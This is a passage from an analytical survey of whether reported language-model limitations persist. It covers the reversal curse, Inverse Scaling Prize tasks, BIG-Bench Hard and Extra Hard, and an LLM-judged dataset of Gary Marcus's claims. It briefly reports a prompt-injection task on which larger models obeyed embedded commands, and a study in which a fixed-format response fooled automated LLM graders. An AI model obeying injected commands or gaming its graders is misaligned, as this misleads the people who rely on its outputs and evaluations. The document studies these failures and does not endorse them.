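*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports the closest result, from a test of 13 models on direct and reverse questions. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions, and the gap narrowed when the models reasoned first. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. The paper concludes that the models store the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it.

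The multiple-choice result may have another explanation. A model that sees "Tom Cruise" among the options can recall his mother's name and compare it with the one in the question, using only the direction it already knows. Written reasoning can work the same way if the model thinks of candidates and checks each one.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model trained to do this on the invented celebrities. Its accuracy improved measurably and rose further with repeated attempts. However, accuracy on the first attempt remained low, and the model did worse than when it had the facts in its prompt. This is probably hard because nothing in the question suggests which candidates to try.

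GPT-5's score is therefore weak evidence that newer models generalise better. Its two scores differ by about nine points, much less than Berglund and colleagues found for GPT-4, but the questions differ, and GPT-5's training text may state many of the facts in both orders. Invented facts avoid this problem because the researcher controls the order. Newer models still fail on invented facts after ordinary training. In Jeon and colleagues' tests on parents and children, Qwen3.5 4B scored 3.0% and 1.0% on the reversed questions, depending on which order it had trained on, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.9% and 6.9%. The tests limited answers to 32 tokens, which left almost no room for written reasoning, and none of these models has more than 8 billion parameters.

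Broader training data can thus hide the reversal curse for well-known facts without removing it for facts that appear in only one order. The best available evidence about model size is from 2023, when results stayed flat up to 175 billion parameters. Nobody has published a similar test at the scale of 2026's frontier models.

### Scoring record

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
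|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues, September 2023: GPT-3 and Llama 1 cannot reverse newly taught facts (narrow), and left-to-right models of any size share this failure (strong) | Invented celebrities, reversed questions | None found; best 86.4%, BERT-Large trained on hidden words, April 2026 | None found; GPT-3 at most 0.1% | Gemma 3 4B after ordinary training, near 0%; frontier models unknown | Persists |
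| Berglund and colleagues, September 2023: GPT-4 names the child for 33% of known parent–child pairs (narrow) | 1,573 celebrity pairs | None found | None found | Later models unknown; GPT-5 scores 74% on other reverse questions | Persists, for want of a later rerun |
| Jeon and colleagues, 2026: left-to-right models of 4 to 8 billion parameters fail to reverse facts taught in one order (narrow) | Parents and children, reversed questions | None found; best 54.0%, Dream 7B, a diffusion model | None found; best 15.9%, Llama 3.1 8B | Every model tested | Persists |

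## Larger samples of failures: the Inverse Scaling Prize, BIG-Bench Hard and the Marcus claims dataset

People remember the reversal curse because it has lasted, and the MATH benchmark because models passed it years before forecasters expected. Limitations that later models overcame after an ordinary delay get less attention, so we can't tell from a list of famous claims how often limitations disappear.

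Suppose researchers publish 100 claims about language models in one year. Later models overturn 30 of them within two years and 50 after a longer time, and 20 still stand. If an enthusiast for scaling writes about ten of the quickly overturned claims and a sceptic writes about ten that still stand, each kind makes up half of their combined list. The true shares are 30% and 20%, and the list omits the 50 claims that took longer to overturn.

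The same problem weakens Alexander's 2022 prediction about DALL-E. In Astral Codex Ten, he supported it with Marcus's lists of GPT's flaws, which by their nature contained no successes.

A fairer sample is a list fixed before later models were tested, with every item counted. The Inverse Scaling Prize and BIG-Bench Hard come close. Both contain only tasks that 2022 models did badly on, so they can show how often later models succeed where earlier ones failed, but not how often new failures appear.

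### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger models usually do better on a task than smaller ones, and inverse scaling is the opposite pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes of $5,000 to $100,000 for tasks that show inverse scaling.

Contestants submitted at least 300 examples per task and plotted the results for GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that only exploited quirks of GPT-3 would not win. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and the answers matched the official ones 98% to 100% of the time, so the tasks were easy for humans.

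The contest received 99 entries over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes. No entry won a second prize or the grand prize, partly because none convincingly showed that the failure would matter in practice.

One winner, Memo Trap, asks a model to change a familiar phrase. In one example, the model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and it chooses between "heavy" and "fonder" as the next word. Larger models chose "fonder" more often, probably because they had memorised the saying more firmly. The task has a flaw, because a model could choose "fonder" and still end the quotation in "heavy" by adding more words.

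Another winner, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone made the right decision by taking a bet. In one example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The average result of such a bet is a large loss:

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

The right answer is therefore no, although David won. The prompt first shows ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model could learn to judge a bet by either its odds or its outcome. Small models guessed, while larger models learned to judge by outcome and consistently got the last question wrong.

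### What larger models did on the eleven tasks

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same prompts to four sizes of PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about four and a half times as much computation as any model in the contest. McKenzie and colleagues later added GPT-4 results that they had received privately for five tasks, and cited OpenAI's own result on Hindsight Neglect. In the table, "U-shaped" means that scores fell and then rose as model size increased.

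| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM as size increases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | U-shaped | No result |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a new ending | U-shaped | Below chance |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Worse | No result |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Worse | No result |
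| Modus Tollens | Judge whether a logical conclusion follows | U-shaped | Near 100% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Worse | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | U-shaped | No result |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | U-shaped | No result |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help explain an event | Worse | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | U-shaped | 100% |
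| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after a misleading example | Better | Near 100% |

Six of the eleven trends reversed in PaLM, one task improved at every size, and four still got worse. This count is a better measure of how failures change than any list of famous examples, because it includes all eleven tasks and they were public before Wei and colleagues reported their results. The reversals also show that performance can fall over several model sizes and then rise at the next.

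A reversed trend does not mean that a task is solved. On four of the six U-shaped tasks (Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Modus Tollens and NeQA), the largest PaLM still scored below the smallest, and on NeQA even the best model performed close to chance. The contest also selected tasks with unusually steep declines, which would tend to look less extreme on a new family of models even if nothing had improved. The contest's use of private models reduces this effect but does not remove it.

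Wei and colleagues suggest that the U-shape comes from an easier task within the real one, which they call a distractor. In one NeQA question, the model has to pick what a beagle is not a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". A small model cannot handle the format and guesses. A medium-sized model can link "beagle" to "dog" but fails to apply the "not", so it answers "dog". A large enough model applies the "not" and answers "pigeon". Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also fits Hindsight Neglect, where GPT-3's accuracy fell with each increase in size, GPT-3.5 scored lower still, and GPT-4 scored 100%.

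The explanation fits Memo Trap less well. GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model, and McKenzie and colleagues thought larger models might rely even more on what they had memorised. In the later transcript, a model correctly counted four r's in a misspelled "strawberrry" and then doubted itself, which suggests a similar pull towards the familiar spelling.

Changing the prompt helped more reliably than increasing model size. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, none of the four tasks whose scores had fallen as models grew still fell across the whole range of sizes. When the example also included a worked explanation, PaLM scored close to 100% on Modus Tollens at every size. Memo Trap improved in models of 8 billion parameters or more, although the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest. Wei and colleagues note that most users don't include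 solved examples, so the original prompts are closer to ordinary use.

McKenzie and colleagues found that examples made every model they tried worse on Sig Figs. Training models to follow instructions made them worse on Resisting Correction, although the task is a simple instruction to repeat a sentence. It may also have contributed to the Prompt Injection failures, since a model that is better at following instructions is also more likely to follow the wrong one.

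### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers from many institutions wrote to test language models. In 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of them as BIG-Bench Hard. They excluded tasks that lacked a human score, had few examples or were hard to mark automatically. They also excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). When asked for an answer directly, GPT-3, PaLM and other models did not beat the average rater on the remaining tasks.

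The tasks include working out dates, judging causes and evaluating logical expressions. Suzgun and colleagues took up to 250 questions from each task, 6,511 in total, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Wei and colleagues cite Suzgun's study among those showing that writing out the steps can greatly raise scores on multi-step problems.

By February 2025, the latest models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped including it in their reports on new models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for replacing it. In three years at most, a collection of tasks on which no model had done as well as an average person stopped distinguishing the best models. How much model size contributed is unknown.

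Kazemi and colleagues also found weaknesses in the test. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and another five had at most five, so a model could score well by guessing. Some questions had shortcuts. In one task, the model names the shape that a drawing command produces, and the answer was "triangle" whenever the command contained exactly three line instructions. Most questions were also short and needed only a few steps.

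### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that needs similar skills. The new word-sorting task, for example, uses an alphabet in which *r* and *p* have swapped places. In another task, dancers trade partners many times, and some trades appear only as "Action 1 repeats".

Making a task harder sometimes took more than one attempt. The old logic task used expressions such as "(not True) or False". Kazemi and colleagues first made these expressions much longer, but a model still got them right by writing the whole expression as one line of Python. They then replaced "True" and "False" with statements that the model had to judge true or false.

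They revised each task until two Google models, one with reasoning training and one without, both scored below 70%. Low scores on the new test are therefore partly a result of its design, a problem Bowman had warned about in tests built from a model's mistakes.

The best model without reasoning training scored 9.8%, and the best with it scored 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, which give much more weight to a model's worst tasks than an ordinary average does:

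harmonic mean = *n* / (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + … + 1/*a*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and each *a* is the accuracy on one task. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%. Kazemi and colleagues also report best scores of 23.9% and 54.2%, which are probably ordinary averages. The large gap between the two kinds of model is consistent with a benefit from reasoning training, though the models may differ in other ways.

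Later evidence comes mostly from small models. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that a model of about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer for each task. Further training on automatically generated reasoning problems raised its score by about a quarter, to 14.29%. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) calls even the strongest reasoning models' scores modest. This is a general remark in the description of a test, so it is weaker evidence about the best 2026 models than a published score would be.

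### The Marcus claims dataset

A much larger collection consists of claims by one critic, Gary Marcus. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the GitHub user davegoldblatt had language models extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT then separately judged the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and nobody checked the verdicts by hand.

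According to davegoldblatt, Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and his specific, technical criticisms held up best. The results varied by subject. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that 57% of 120 claims about hallucination (models stating false things as fact) were supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble were contradicted. The other 43% of the hallucination claims weren't necessarily wrong, since some could be undecided.

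The evidence went most strongly against claims that deep learning is "hitting a wall", which Marcus first made in 2022. davegoldblatt added that Marcus made more of these claims as the evidence against them grew. However, no test defines what counts as a wall. Marcus told Fortune (August 2025) that GPT-5 was not the leap many people had expected, which is compatible with continued progress. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter cited remaining mistakes in counting as proof of a wall, and another cited progress from reinforcement learning as proof that there was none.

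Many of the claims are about things other than what models can do, such as company finances, the stock market or the names Tesla gives its driving software. The verdicts on these can also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, after a market fall, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the bubble "may finally have popped". Eight months earlier, the dataset had listed many of his bubble claims as contradicted.

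Participants in the discussion also objected to what the dataset counts. One "supported" claim is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Another is that the public "hasn't quite realized what's not possible yet", which is too vague to test. Each of these counts as much as the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall. A critic can therefore raise his score by making many safe statements, even if his main prediction is wrong. A fairer score would weight each claim by how many informed people disagreed with it at the time, but the dataset does not record this.

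The method is also circular, because language models judged claims about the failings of language models. davegoldblatt conceded this and had no full answer. The main figures come from Claude's verdicts, which came without sources or reasons, so a reader who doubts one has to research the claim from scratch. davegoldblatt called the dataset closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict".

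Two other studies give some idea of how reliable such verdicts are:

- HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports that ChatGPT judged more than 700 scientific claims as true or false with about 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the researchers put its real performance at (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60%. When they asked the same question ten times, some claims came out true five times and false five times.
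- Lenz, a fact-checking company, had five leading models rate claims from its users on a five-point scale. The models did not all agree on 63% of 997 claims. Some of these disagreements were small, but on 23% of the claims the two most distant ratings were at least two points apart.

Neither study used Marcus's claims. Random errors would also partly cancel out in a percentage based on 120 claims, though a shared bias would not. The two models had broadly agreed on the bubble claims, but they would also have agreed if both had learned from similar articles.

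### Whether a pass shows the ability

In *Line Goes Up?* (2025), James Fodor argues more generally that a high benchmark score is poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is named after. (He is a researcher at the University of Melbourne, not the Fodor who argued in 1988 that neural networks do not explain systematic thought.) His two main reasons are that test questions leak into training data and that developers design models to score well on well-known tests. He adds that researchers rarely check whether a test predicts performance on real work, and that a task that requires intelligence from a person may not require it from a machine.

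One of his examples is SciEval, a science test that includes freshly generated questions. GPT-4 got 65% of its public physics questions right but only 26% of the generated ones. Scores on a public test can therefore greatly overstate how well a model answers new questions of the same kind.

BIG-Bench Hard supports part of this argument. A model that had learned to answer "triangle" whenever it saw three line instructions would pass those questions without understanding shapes. But the low scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard are weak evidence that models passed the earlier tasks without understanding them, because the new tasks are much harder by design. A student who fails to multiply ten-digit numbers may still know how to multiply two-digit ones. A direct test would use new questions of the same difficulty, as GSM-Symbolic did for school math problems.

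The Inverse Scaling Prize supports Fodor more clearly, and its evidence doesn't depend on a leak. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "yes". Small models scored near 100%, probably because they answered "yes" to everything, and larger ones scored near zero. GPT-4's near-perfect score might come from sound logic or from the same habit. A model can also pass Repetitive Algebra by copying the most common answer in the prompt. So two of GPT-4's three best results are weak evidence of the ability the tasks were meant to test.

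The same tasks also show that a failure can mislead. A model that chooses "fonder" in Memo Trap may be partway through a longer sentence, and PaLM's scores on Modus Tollens rose from poor to near-perfect when its prompt included a worked example. Fodor's argument is mostly about passes, but doubts about what a test measures should apply to failures too.

The Marcus dataset has no pass mark, so the objection applies to the models that judged it. Fodor cites a study in which a simple program gave the same response to every instruction, in a format designed to fool automated graders, and succeeded about 80% of the time even with advanced graders such as GPT-4. The example shows that a fluent judge can reward the form of a statement over its content, though davegoldblatt's models were not facing deliberate tricks.

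Much of Fodor's evidence about altered questions comes from BERT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were already old in 2025, so it has the problem of outdated evidence that Bowman described. His argument is also weaker for problems that nobody had solved before, because their answers cannot have leaked. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, but argue that success on individual tasks is not general intelligence. This is a different claim from saying that the success is an illusion, and it is easier to defend.

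### Scoring record: the Inverse Scaling Prize

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, June 2023: larger models do worse at judging bets, logic and repetitive algebra (narrow) | Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens, Repetitive Algebra | PaLM on Modus Tollens with a worked example, near 100%, by 2023 | GPT-4, near 100% on all three, in the same paper; no lag | Unknown; a model can pass two of the three without the reasoning | Dissolved by scale, provisionally |
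| McKenzie and colleagues, June 2023: larger models recite famous phrases when told to change them (narrow) | Memo Trap | None found | None found; GPT-4 below chance | Later models unknown | Persists, for want of a later rerun |
| McKenzie and colleagues, June 2023: larger models do worse on the other seven tasks (narrow) | Seven winning tasks | Not established | Not established; GPT-4 does well on Into the Unknown | Later models unknown | Persists, for want of a later rerun |

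### Scoring record: BIG-Bench Hard and the Marcus claims

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, 2022: no model beats the average human rater on 23 tasks (narrow) | BIG-Bench Hard | Leading models, above 90%, by February 2025; lag at most about three years | Not established | Harder tasks of the same kinds | Dissolved with aids |
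| Kazemi and colleagues, February 2025: the best models score 9.8% and 44.8% (narrow) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | None found; best 44.8% | None found | Most tasks for small models; no 2026 score found for leading models | Persists |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall (strong) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not scored |
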